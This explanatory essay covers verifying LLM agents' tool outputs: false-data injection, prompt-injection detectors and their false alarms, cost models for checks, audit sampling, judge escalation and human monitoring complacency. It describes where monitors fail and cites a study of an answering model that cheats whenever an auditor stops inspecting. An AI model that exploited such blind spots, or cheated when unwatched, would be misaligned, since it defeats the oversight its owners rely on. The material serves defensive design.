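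A better formula would not help with the last two rows. Working meters would report 80, 40 and 120 if line A really carried 80 megawatts, so a check that flagged those readings would raise a false alarm whenever that happened. Like the agent in the first section, the checker has to respond the same way in two situations that produce the same observations.

Accidental errors can also take this form. If a table lists every amount in thousands of dollars and the agent reads them as dollars, every total still equals the sum of its parts. A check on the totals would pass, and the agent's answer would be wrong by a factor of a thousand. A single broken meter usually produces something like the second row, which is easy to catch.

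The remedy is an independent check, which here means readings from meters that the attacker can't alter. *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks* (2013) examines which meters a grid operator should secure to protect a chosen set of quantities from undetectable attacks at the lowest cost. In the example above, securing only the total meter rules out the third row but not the fourth. Securing only the meter on line A protects the figure for line A, but an attacker could still change line B and the total together. If any two of the three meters are secured, the attacker can't change any of the quantities without creating a contradiction.

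An attack on a real grid would be much harder than the algebra suggests. In a longer version of their paper, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) point out that the attacker must know the grid's current layout, which changes often and which power companies normally keep inside their control centres. Many meters are physically protected, and experienced operators might notice something odd. The linear model is also an approximation that becomes less accurate for large grids. But the attacker may not need many meters. In simulations of a test grid with 1,122 meters, controlling 10 was enough in most cases to put a chosen error into one quantity.

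An agent may be easier to attack than a power grid, because an attacker can write several web pages that agree with one another without access to a substation.

### One sensor, then two

On the Boeing 737 MAX, a flight-control function called MCAS pushed the nose down when the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air) became too high. The aircraft had two independent angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the fuselage, but MCAS originally relied on only one of them.

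Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people in all. A review by the American aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), found that wrong data from a single sensor activated MCAS in both cases. On the Lion Air aircraft, an earlier repair had left the replacement sensor miscalibrated, and nobody detected the error. The US House Transportation Committee (2020) found that multiple factors led to the two accidents and that MCAS was a key factor in both.

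The faulty readings were quiet errors. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020), which set the conditions for the aircraft to fly again, distinguishes two kinds of sensor failure. If the sensor's electrical circuit fails, the system labels the data invalid and MCAS doesn't use it. If the circuit works but the angle is wrong, the system passes the value on as valid, which is what happened in both accidents.

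The new software compares the two sensors. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set period, it disables MCAS for the rest of the flight and alerts the crew. Boeing based the 5.5-degree threshold on the sensors' mechanical and electrical tolerances and on brief differences in airflow between the two sides of the aircraft. The threshold had to allow for normal variation while still stopping bad data from activating MCAS, the same compromise as in the three-standard-deviation rule.

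Two sensors can reveal a disagreement, but they can't show which one is wrong. Several commenters on the draft rule, including the British Airline Pilots Association, wanted a third value so that the computer could discard whichever one disagreed with the other two and keep MCAS running. The FAA replied that the aircraft can fly and land safely without MCAS, so the computer doesn't need to determine which sensor is right. An agent that finds two conflicting revenue figures may not have a similar fallback, because it still has to answer the question.

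The comparison also depends on the sensors being independent. Each sensor's data reaches each of the two flight-control computers by its own path, so a fault in one computer can't corrupt the data on its way to the other. If both sensors failed at the same time and in the same way, the comparison would not detect the error. The FAA considered this very unlikely but also relied on two limits in the new software. MCAS can activate only once each time the sensed angle becomes too high, and its strength is limited so that the pilots can still control the aircraft.

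Boeing intended every 737 MAX to warn its pilots when the angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. Because of a mistake in the display software, the warning worked only on aircraft whose airline had bought an optional angle-of-attack indicator. On the others, the crew got no warning even when the sensor readings conflicted.

### Contracts for tool outputs

Panthi and Abdelfattah bring the same kind of check to agents. Their system, Outcome Monitors, learns rules about each tool's results from earlier runs in which the tools worked. They call these rules *contracts*. A contract can require that:

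- a number such as a price is positive;
- a field repeats what the agent asked for, such as the flight number;
- a status or currency is one of a few known values;
- two numbers keep a fixed linear relationship;
- a pair of dates is in the right order.

The program accepts a rule only if it held in every earlier result and there were enough examples. The minimum is two to four, depending on the type of rule. The program extracted 15,041 rules from 400 workflows in under two seconds, without calling a language model.

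When a result breaks a rule, the monitor still passes it to the agent, but adds a short note that names the broken rule and lists tools the agent could use to recover. Panthi and Abdelfattah call this note a receipt. The agent can follow the advice or ignore it.

The monitor was tested mainly on ToolMaze, a benchmark in which tools fail partway through a task and the agent has to find another way to finish. It was also tested on τ-bench, a simulated shop where agents handle customers' requests.

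| Test | Tasks completed without the monitor | Tasks completed with it |
|---|---|---|
| ToolMaze, four DeepSeek and Qwen models | 35 of 320 (10.9%) | 90 of 320 (28.1%) |
| ToolMaze, MiniMax M3 | 5 of 80 (6%) | 20 of 80 (25%) |
| τ-bench, impossible order status | 6 of 50 (12%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |
| τ-bench, payment that doesn't match the items | 35 of 50 (70%) | 35 of 50 (70%) |
| ToolMaze without any fault | 74 of 114 (65%) | 74 of 114 (65%) |

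The τ-bench rows are for DeepSeek V4 Flash, whose overall completion rate rose by 14 percentage points, compared with 12 for the larger DeepSeek V4 Pro. On ToolMaze, the prompt already included an instruction to consider whether returned data was coherent and usable, so the notes helped beyond what that general instruction had achieved. Most ToolMaze tasks still failed, and the monitor helped little where agents could usually finish despite the fault. In a further test on AppWorld, the monitor flagged the fault in all 32 tasks, but agents completed 25 of them with or without the monitor.

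Follow-up experiments on ToolMaze cast some doubt on how much of the gain comes from catching errors. In one, the researchers attached a general warning to every tool result, whether or not the result was correct. Agents completed 29 of 114 runs with no warning and 30 with the warning alone. Adding a list of alternative tools to the warning raised that to 43.

Another experiment varied the timing of a note that included the list. Agents completed 26 of 114 runs without notes, 33 when the note came with the suspicious result, 32 when it came with the next result that passed the check, and 46 when every result had a note. The agents therefore seem to have benefited mostly from learning that other tools existed, and hardly at all from learning which result was bad. However, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 18 points or more, so timing may still have a moderate effect.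 Using the check reduced the number of notes to between 80 and 91 per model, compared with about 600 when every result had one.

The rules also limit what the monitor can find. It flagged 79.6% of the quiet errors in ToolMaze, but those may resemble the errors that the researchers thought to write rules for. In a harder test, it flagged about 46% of errors that were modelled on the incidents in Wu's personal-assistant system and written without knowledge of the contracts. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, it caught 25 of 30 errors in structured values, such as a field of the wrong type, but only 6 of 27 within plausible text.

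The monitor caught error pages returned as content in 3 of 10 cases, substituted reference numbers in 1 of 9, and truncated results in none of 8. A truncated list can satisfy every rule about the items that remain. A substituted reference number resembles the store error from the first section, where a real value appeared in the wrong place.

The monitor wrongly flagged 1.39% of correct results in ToolMaze. It also flagged 0.80% of 53,078 recorded responses from 427 public tools. No errors had been planted in these responses, but some of the flagged ones were real errors.

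### A monitor that mostly declined to answer

A monitor that can stop an agent is easy to overrate, because a stopped agent can't give a wrong answer. The revised version of *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, April 2026) examines such a monitor and withdraws the favourable claims of earlier versions.

The monitor uses no language model and takes about seven millionths of a second per run. It withholds the answer after a second failed tool call, or if the answer contains a number that appears in none of the tool outputs. With GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, it withheld 33.5% of answers over 600 tasks. The share of tasks that ended in a wrong answer fell from 55.8% to 32.8%.

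That looks like a large improvement until one compares it with withholding answers at random. A program that withheld the same share of answers without looking at them would leave

55.8% × (1 − 0.335) ≈ 37.1%

of tasks with a wrong answer. Random withholding would therefore have achieved about 19 of the monitor's 23 points.

The rule for failed calls worked much better than the rule for unsupported numbers. Of the 139 answers that the monitor withheld after failed calls, 85% were for tasks that the agent got wrong when it ran without the monitor. Of the 62 answers withheld because of an unsupported number, only 24% were for such tasks, far below the 56% of all tasks that the agent got wrong. This was partly because the rule treated list numbering and parts of dates as unsupported numbers.

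Even these results overstate the monitor's performance, because they come from a crude scoring method that looked for words shared with a reference text. Gurram re-scored 475 of the tasks with a program that worked out what the tools should have returned. The monitor had withheld 186 answers, and without the monitor, the agent got 100 of those tasks wrong. A random choice of 186 tasks would have included about 130 that the agent got wrong. Some of the shortfall may come from variation between runs, but the re-scoring gives no evidence that the monitor could identify wrong answers.

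The monitor also failed to catch errors that cause no visible failure, the kind that matter most here. Gurram intercepted the agent's first tool call and changed one argument, for instance from London to Manchester, so the tool returned correct weather data for the wrong city. When the altered call ran normally, 71.0% of final answers were wrong, compared with 26.3% for the same tasks without the change. The monitor's failed-call rule fired in 3.2% of runs with an altered argument and 3.5% of runs without one, so it did not distinguish between them.

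The rule about unsupported numbers can't catch such an error either. If the agent reports Manchester's temperature as London's, the number does appear in a tool output.

A better check would compare the city in the call that actually ran with the city in the user's request. The request is independent evidence because the fault came later and didn't change it. In a replay of the recorded runs, this check separated the altered runs from the others. But the experiment had introduced the same mismatch that the check detects, so Gurram presents the check only as a direction for further work.

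### How false alarms build up over a task

A low false-alarm rate for each output can still disrupt a large share of tasks. If a check wrongly flags a fraction *f* of sound outputs, and a task involves *n* of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

as long as the alarms are independent. With f = 1% and n = 50, the result is 39%. With 200 outputs, it is 87%. To keep false alarms to 5% of tasks with 50 outputs, the check could wrongly flag only about one output in a thousand.

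The best measurements of this effect come from tests of detectors for injected instructions, which would miss most false data but also screen tool outputs. In October 2026, *Passing the Test You Trained On* re-evaluated fifteen of these detectors. The study replayed the correct tool calls for two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, with no attack and no language model, so that the tool outputs were certain to be harmless. It counted a task as stopped if the detector flagged any of the task's tool outputs.

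The false-alarm rates ranged from 0% to over 90%. The table shows five detectors on AgentDojo, where 97 tasks produced 339 outputs, or about 3.5 per task. We calculated the last column from the formula.

| Detector | Harmless outputs flagged | Tasks stopped | Tasks stopped if alarms were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 71% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 71% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 28.9% | 32% |
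| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 3% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0% |

ProtectAI v2 flagged fewer than a third of the outputs but would have stopped more than two thirds of the tasks, even though the tasks were short. The formula's estimates are close to the measured figures but mostly too high. The gap is wider on τ-bench, where ProtectAI v2 flagged 66.9% of outputs. If its alarms had been independent, it would have stopped about 92% of those tasks, but the measured figure is 80.3%.

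One reason for the gap is that false alarms tend to cluster. A detector that flags one harmless output will probably flag others like it. PIGuard, for example, gave its highest suspicion score to a message that said only that a password had been updated. Clustering leaves some tasks unaffected but makes others fail every time, so a user who wanted to change a password could not fix the problem by trying again.

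A poor detector still performs poorly when its alarm threshold is raised to limit false alarms. With its threshold set to flag only 1% of harmless outputs, PIGuard caught 2.1% of the injected instructions in AgentDojo. At the same false-alarm rate, it caught 95.1% of those in an older benchmark of emails, tables and code, but its training data included more than a thousand examples from that benchmark. The study concludes that detectors work on inputs that have the same form as their training data. Horizon-Labs, which was trained on text that resembles agents' tool outputs, caught 82.2% of the injected instructions in AgentDojo and all of them in τ-bench.

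Even Horizon-Labs would raise false alarms on many long tasks. It flagged 0.7% of harmless outputs in τ-bench. At that rate, about 30% of tasks with 50 outputs would have at least one false alarm, if the alarms were independent.

An owner can estimate a detector's false-alarm rate in advance by running it on harmless outputs from their own agent. The rate on other text is a poor guide, and even the format of the output can matter. In the study, removing the field names from AgentDojo's outputs and leaving only the values lowered PIGuard's false-alarm rate at its normal threshold from 20.0% to 6.7%, and it caught about as many injected instructions as before.

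False alarms accumulate over a long task because each new output can trigger one. Repeating a check doesn't help it catch an error it missed, because a false claim that satisfies a rule once will satisfy it every time the agent encounters it. Adding more checks of the same kind therefore produces more false alarms without necessarily catching more errors.

The harm from a false alarm also depends on whether the alarm stops the agent. Outcome Monitors wrongly flagged at least one result in 14 of the 114 fault-free ToolMaze runs. The monitor only gave advice, so the agents could continue, and they completed as many tasks as they did without it. In five cases the agent succeeded only with the monitor, and in five only without it. If the monitor had stopped the agent at each alarm, none of those 14 runs could have finished.

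## How much checking is worth its cost?

A check is worth making when it prevents more loss, on average, than it costs, counting its false alarms. For a single tool output, let

- π be the chance that the output is wrong;
- *h* the chance that, if it is wrong, the check finds the error and the agent corrects it;
- *L* the loss that the correction avoids;
- *k* the cost of making the check;
- *f* the check's false-alarm rate;
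- *F* the cost of each false alarm.

Checking then pays when

πhL > k + (1 − π)fF

Suppose a wrong answer costs a company $100 and a check costs 10 cents. The check leads to a correction for 60% of errors and flags 5% of sound outputs, and each false alarm wastes $2 of somebody's time. The condition becomes

60π > 0.1 + 0.1 × (1 − π), or π > 0.2 ÷ 60.1 ≈ 0.33%

Checking every output is worth the cost to the company if more than about one in 300 is wrong. If 1% of 10,000 outputs are wrong, checking them all saves $6,000 and costs $1,990. If only 0.1% are wrong, checking them all saves $600 and costs $1,999.

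The break-even point moves a good deal when one of the assumptions changes:

| Change to the example | Checking pays if more than this share is wrong |
|---|---|
| None | 0.33% |
| The check corrects 10% of errors | 2.0% |
| Each check costs $1 | 1.8% |
| Each false alarm costs $20 | 1.8% |
| Hit and false-alarm rates from Kraishan's pooled runs | 1.1% |

The last row is too favourable, because Kraishan's agents often noticed an error without recovering from it. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, measured the gap between detecting failures and correcting them. Simple programs recomputed the totals in an agent's answer and checked whether it had made every call the task required, which caught 96% of failed runs. Dubey then returned each flagged run to an earlier step, told the agent which check had failed, and let it continue. This rescued 45% of these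 failures, against 16% for simply running the steps again, and raised the success rate over 120 runs from 52% to 73%. For the whole procedure, *h* was therefore about 0.43. Many of the failures were the agent's own arithmetic mistakes, but when the tool itself was broken, trying again returned the same broken result.

The cost *k* can also be larger than it looks. Attempting a whole task a second time roughly doubles the running time, as in Tao and Yin's comparison. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark of programs that verify citations, found that language models cost about a hundred times as much per entry as rule-based tools. Letting the models use tools multiplied that cost by another two to five without a proportional gain. *HALLMARK* concludes that checking citations with a language model is worthwhile only where false citations are common, or where a person will later filter out the false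 alarms.

### Actions that cannot be undone

The loss *L* depends on what the agent does with the output. If the agent puts a wrong figure in a draft that somebody will review anyway, catching it early might save only $5, so the check in the example above would pay for itself only if more than 6.5% of outputs were wrong. If the agent uses the same figure to set the amount of a $10,000 payment that nobody can recall, the break-even error rate falls to 0.0033%, or about one output in 30,000.

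This is a reason to attach checks to actions. An agent that makes 200 tool calls before one payment could leave most of them unchecked and, just before sending the payment, verify the few facts it depends on. A check made after the payment would have an *h* of zero.

Some checks at this point require very few resources. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tested a program that examines shell commands (typed instructions to a computer) before they run. On 9,930 commands for 482 tools, it caught 95.8% of the invalid ones and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones. A version that could decline to judge when unsure caught the same share of invalid commands, with a false alarm rate of 7.0%.

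Althoubi also studied file edits, where an out-of-date observation can do lasting damage. An edit that replaces line 40 is only safe if the file hasn't changed since the agent last read it. When the contents had shifted by one line, edits by line number corrupted 99.1% of files. A method that first looked for the expected surrounding text, and refused the edit if the match was uncertain, made one silent mistake in 8,320 trials. But this method also refuses some edits it could have made correctly.

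### Where to set the alarm

Many checks return a degree of suspicion, so the owner has to choose the level at which the agent should stop. By then the company has already paid for the check, and *k* no longer matters. If *p* is the chance that the output is wrong given its score, and stopping always leads to a correction, the agent should stop when

pL > (1 − p)F, or p > F ÷ (F + L)

If a missed error costs $100 and a false alarm costs $2, the agent should stop when the chance of an error is above 2 ÷ 102, or about 2%, so it should act on an alarm even if 49 out of 50 such alarms are false. If stopping leads to a correction only 45% of the time, the threshold rises to about 4%.

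To apply this to a score, the owner can compare how often corrupted and sound outputs receive it. Stopping pays when the score is more common among corrupted outputs by a factor of at least

(1 − π)F ÷ (πL)

This factor is 99 × 0.02, or about 2, when 1% of outputs are wrong, and about 20 when 0.1% are wrong. The table shows the hit and false-alarm rates that this rule would produce under the bell-curve model behind d′. The first detector has the d′ of 0.84 calculated from Kraishan's quiet errors, and the second has a much higher d′.

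| Outputs that are wrong | Best rates with d′ = 0.84 | Best rates with d′ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% hits, 95% false alarms | 98% hits, 18% false alarms |
| 1% | 35% hits, 11% false alarms | 90% hits, 4% false alarms |
| 0.1% | 0.08% hits, 0.003% false alarms | 69% hits, 0.6% false alarms |

With the weaker detector, the best policy goes from stopping at nearly every output to stopping at almost none. At a base rate of 0.1%, its evidence is too weak to justify even a $2 interruption, and buying a better check would help the owner more than adjusting the threshold. These figures treat each alarm separately, but false alarms accumulate over a long task, and *F* is much larger if an alarm ends the whole task.

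### When the check may share the fault

A cheap check often runs through the same software as the tool it is checking. In *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation*, Anand and Singh (2026) worked out when to pay for a more independent check. In their model, a tool switches between a healthy and a degraded state, and its owner can't see which state it is in. The owner can skip checking, run a cheap test that loses some of its power when the tool degrades, or pay more for one of two checks that keep their power. The owner uses a noisy warning signal to update *b*, the estimated probability that the tool is degraded.

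Under these assumptions, if the cheap test is worth using at all, the owner should use it while *b* is below a single threshold. Above that threshold, the best policy may be an independent check or no check at all.

An invented example shows why. A cheap test costs 10 cents, corrects 60% of errors when the tool is healthy and corrects none when it has degraded. An independent reviewer costs $1 and always corrects 60%. An error costs $100, and neither check raises false alarms. If 5% of outputs are wrong, the average gains per output are

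Cheap test: 0.05 × 100 × 0.6 × (1 − b) − 0.1 = 2.9 − 3b

Reviewer: 0.05 × 100 × 0.6 − 1 = 2

The cheap test is better when *b* is below 30%. If only 1% of outputs are wrong, the reviewer costs more than it saves, so the owner should use the cheap test when *b* is below about 83% and skip checking above that.

In practice, *b* should be the chance that the test has failed given that the output is wrong. A broken tool may be what made the output wrong, so this chance can be close to one even if the tool seldom breaks. Anand and Singh assume that the two events are independent. Their experiments simulate the model itself, and they present them as checks on the mathematics.

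The model also shows how errors build up when each step of a long process takes over the work of the one before. If every step adds a new error with probability *g* and a check corrects an inherited error with probability *h*, the share of corrupted work settles at

g ÷ (g + h − gh)

When *g* is 2%, the share stays at 3.3% if *h* is 0.6, and at 17% if *h* is only 0.1. Without any check, it eventually reaches 100%. The $100 in the earlier examples is therefore too low for an early output that many later steps depend on.

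### Deterring an attacker

So far π has been a fixed number. An attacker who knows how often the owner checks can decide whether an attack is worth trying, so π depends on the checking policy.

Suppose the attacker gains *G* if a false output goes undetected and loses *P* if the owner catches it. The owner checks a randomly chosen share *s* of outputs, and each check catches an attack with probability *h*. The attacker's average gain is

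(1 − sh)G − shP

This is zero or less, and the attack no longer pays, when

s ≥ G ÷ [h(G + P)]

The table shows the result when *h* is 0.6 and an attacker who is caught loses $1,000, for example because a marketplace removes their tool.

| Attacker's gain from one success | Share the owner must check |
|---|---|
| $100 | 15% |
| $1,000 | 83% |
| $1,500 | 100% |
| More than $1,500 | Checking cannot deter the attack |

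A single sampling rate for all payments would therefore be a mistake. A rate of 15% would deter an attacker from falsifying small payments but not large ones. The selection of outputs to check also has to be unpredictable, since an attacker who knows which ones the owner will check can falsify the others.

If *P* is zero, the required share is 1 ÷ *h*, which is at least 100%. Someone who anonymously posts a false claim on a web page is close to this case, because they lose almost nothing when an agent rejects it and can post another. Sampling won't deter them, so the decisive actions need a check every time. That check is meant to block the attack, but with an *h* of 0.6 it would still let 40% of attempts through.

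*Deterring the Smuggling of Nuclear Weapons in Container Freight* reached a similar result. It models terrorists who decide whether to ship a bomb to the United States, and finds that inspecting every container is likely to be necessary unless the defender can retaliate severely.

Even where sampling deters cheating, it is hard to sustain. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies a game between a model that answers questions and an auditor that decides whether to inspect the answers. The formula above, with *h* = 1, gives the audit rate that removes the incentive to cheat. But the auditor inspects only when a catch is likely enough to outweigh the costs of inspections and false alarms. Heavier penalties stop the first model from cheating, so the auditor has nothing to find and stops inspecting, which restores the incentive to cheat. Because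 the game has no stable equilibrium, Agarwal and colleagues adjust the rewards during training.

An owner who applied the cost inequality month by month would fall into the same cycle. After a year without an attack, π would look close to zero, and the inequality would favour stopping the checks that had kept it there. In *Audit Games* (2013), the defender avoids this by committing to a random inspection policy before the attacker chooses a target. The model also includes the defender's cost of punishing people, so the heaviest penalty isn't necessarily the best one.

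### Calling an expensive judge only when needed

As a middle option between checking everything and sampling at random, an owner can run a cheap monitor on every step and call an expensive judge only when the monitor flags a problem. This *selective escalation* saves money, but errors the monitor misses never reach the judge.

Suppose a monitor that costs almost nothing passes 80% of errors and 10% of sound outputs to a judge. The judge costs 10 cents per call, catches 55% of the errors it checks and wrongly flags 5% of the sound outputs. If their mistakes are independent, the pair catches 0.8 × 0.55, or 44%, of errors and flags only 0.5% of sound outputs. If each missed error costs $100 and each false alarm costs $2, the pair pays for itself when more than about 0.05% of outputs are wrong, compared with 0.36% for using the judge on every output. Above about 1.6%, using the judge on every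 output saves more money than the pair because it catches more errors.

Dubey tested selective escalation without running a language model. A program generated simulated telemetry for each step, such as its length, delay and any error flags. With a hypothetical judge that caught 90% of failures and wrongly flagged 2% of sound cases, escalation achieved 82% of the detection that judging every step would have provided, with 8% of the judge calls.

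Dubey then measured a real judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 161 prompts from recorded agent runs. It caught 54.8% of failures and wrongly flagged 5.2% of sound cases. With these rates, the simulation still used only 6% of the calls, but the recovered detection fell to 43%. Estimates that assume a good judge may therefore be too optimistic. The simulation doesn't show what escalation would achieve with real agents, and a newer judge might do better.

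The average also obscures a weakness of the real judge that matters for false tool outputs. The judge caught all 21 cases in which the agent had drifted from its goal, but only 18% of those in which the agent had received corrupted content. Dubey's lightweight monitor caught all the corrupted content in the same set of runs, but on other sets it caught at most 20% of the cases in which a tool returned the wrong document. Dubey concludes that no record of the agent's behaviour can reveal a wrong number that looks normal, so escalation needs outside evidence to catch one.

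### People as monitors

Many owners send the final alarm or approval to a person. *h* is fixed in the cost inequality, but a person's hit rate depends on how often errors occur and what else the person is doing.

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people steered and managed fuel by hand in a simulated flight while an automatic system monitored for malfunctions. They had to step in when the system missed one. Its reliability stayed constant for some people and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system detected its failures much less often than those with the alternating one. When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently whatever the system's reliability.

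*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) reports a very similar experiment with 24 people. The automatic system caught either 14 or 9 of the 16 malfunctions in each ten-minute period. People whose system alternated between the two levels soon caught more than 80% of the malfunctions it missed. People whose system stayed at one level remained well below that, with no significant difference between the higher and lower levels. When the system stopped working altogether near the end, they improved but didn't catch up with the alternating group.

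According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, complacency affects both experts and beginners, and simple practice doesn't overcome it. The related tendency to follow faulty automated advice persists despite training and instructions.

People also miss a target much more often when it seldom appears, as Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 with observers searching images. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that in later experiments, rarity alone raised miss rates from about 10% to 30% or 40%. In a game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players looking for illegal items spotted 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

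Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that rarity made observers more reluctant to report a target but had no reliable effect on their sensitivity. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts toward reluctance, so the combined estimate may be too high. The shift is partly sensible because the best threshold in the earlier table also rises as errors become rarer. It is a mistake when a miss does so much harm that the threshold should have stayed low.

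Some of these misses are easy to prevent. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that observers missed fewer targets when they could correct their responses, which suggests that some misses were hasty reactions. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* found that mixing in known targets and telling observers afterwards how they had done reduced misses. The benefit for each kind of target depended on how often that kind appeared among the probes, so it may not extend to errors that whoever chooses the probes hasn't thought of.

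People also commonly neglect an aid whose alarms keep proving false, often because its designers set the alarm threshold without considering how rare the fault is. If an agent's alarms are right 2% of the time, investigating all of them may be worthwhile on average, but a person who has dismissed forty in a row may not investigate the next.

All of this applies directly to the people who supervise agents. The base-rate arithmetic also applies to language models acting as monitors, because it holds for any detector. A model's threshold can change while its sensitivity stays the same, as the test with AI-written texts showed. Planting known errors is useful for models too, because it measures *h*.

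Human complacency is only an analogy for what happens in models. A model's weights don't change between calls, so a separate judge that starts fresh with each output can't grow complacent over time. An agent in a long task keeps its earlier observations in its context, and a hundred sound outputs might make it less likely to question the next, but there appears to be no direct test of this. People did well when monitoring was their only task, and models may also check better when they aren't in the middle of a plan, as Kraishan suggested. This resemblance is a reason to test separate checkers, but it doesn't show that people and models fail for the same reason.

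### When checking improves ordinary work

The calculations above assume that *k* is positive, so that checking is always a net loss when the tools are sound, but this may not be true. In Engländer and colleagues' experiments with planted solutions, some prompts to examine the environment also improved success on ordinary tasks. If examining the environment helps an agent do its work, *k* can be negative, and checking can be worthwhile even when no output is wrong.

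In *SWE-VERIFIER*, Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026) found something similar with coding agents. They trained a small model to score each action an agent proposed. If the score was low, the agent generated alternatives and the small model chose among them. The table gives results for MiniMax-M2.7 on the 500 tasks of SWE-Bench Verified.

| Procedure | Steps checked | Tasks solved | Relative cost |
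|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | 0% | 75.5% | 1.00 |
| The agent compares its own alternatives at every step | 100% | 75.3% | 3.35 |
| The small model checks selected steps | 3.4% | 77.2% | 1.09 |

The gain of 1.7 points is not much larger than the reported uncertainty in the scores, but a second model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, gained about as much at 1.13 times the cost. Both cost figures leave out the cost of running the small model. In a preliminary test, checking only the steps in which the agent was finishing its work solved 76.6% of tasks at 1.29 times the cost, while checking every step solved 76.0% at 2.32 times. Checking at regular intervals instead didn't give the same benefit.

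Zou and colleagues planted no false observations, so their results concern *k* but don't show what *h* is for quiet errors. Yang and colleagues, however, found that one form of checking, an instruction to compare outputs with prior knowledge, lowered accuracy when search results and summaries were sound. An owner can find out whether *k* is positive or negative by running the same tasks on sound outputs with and without the check.
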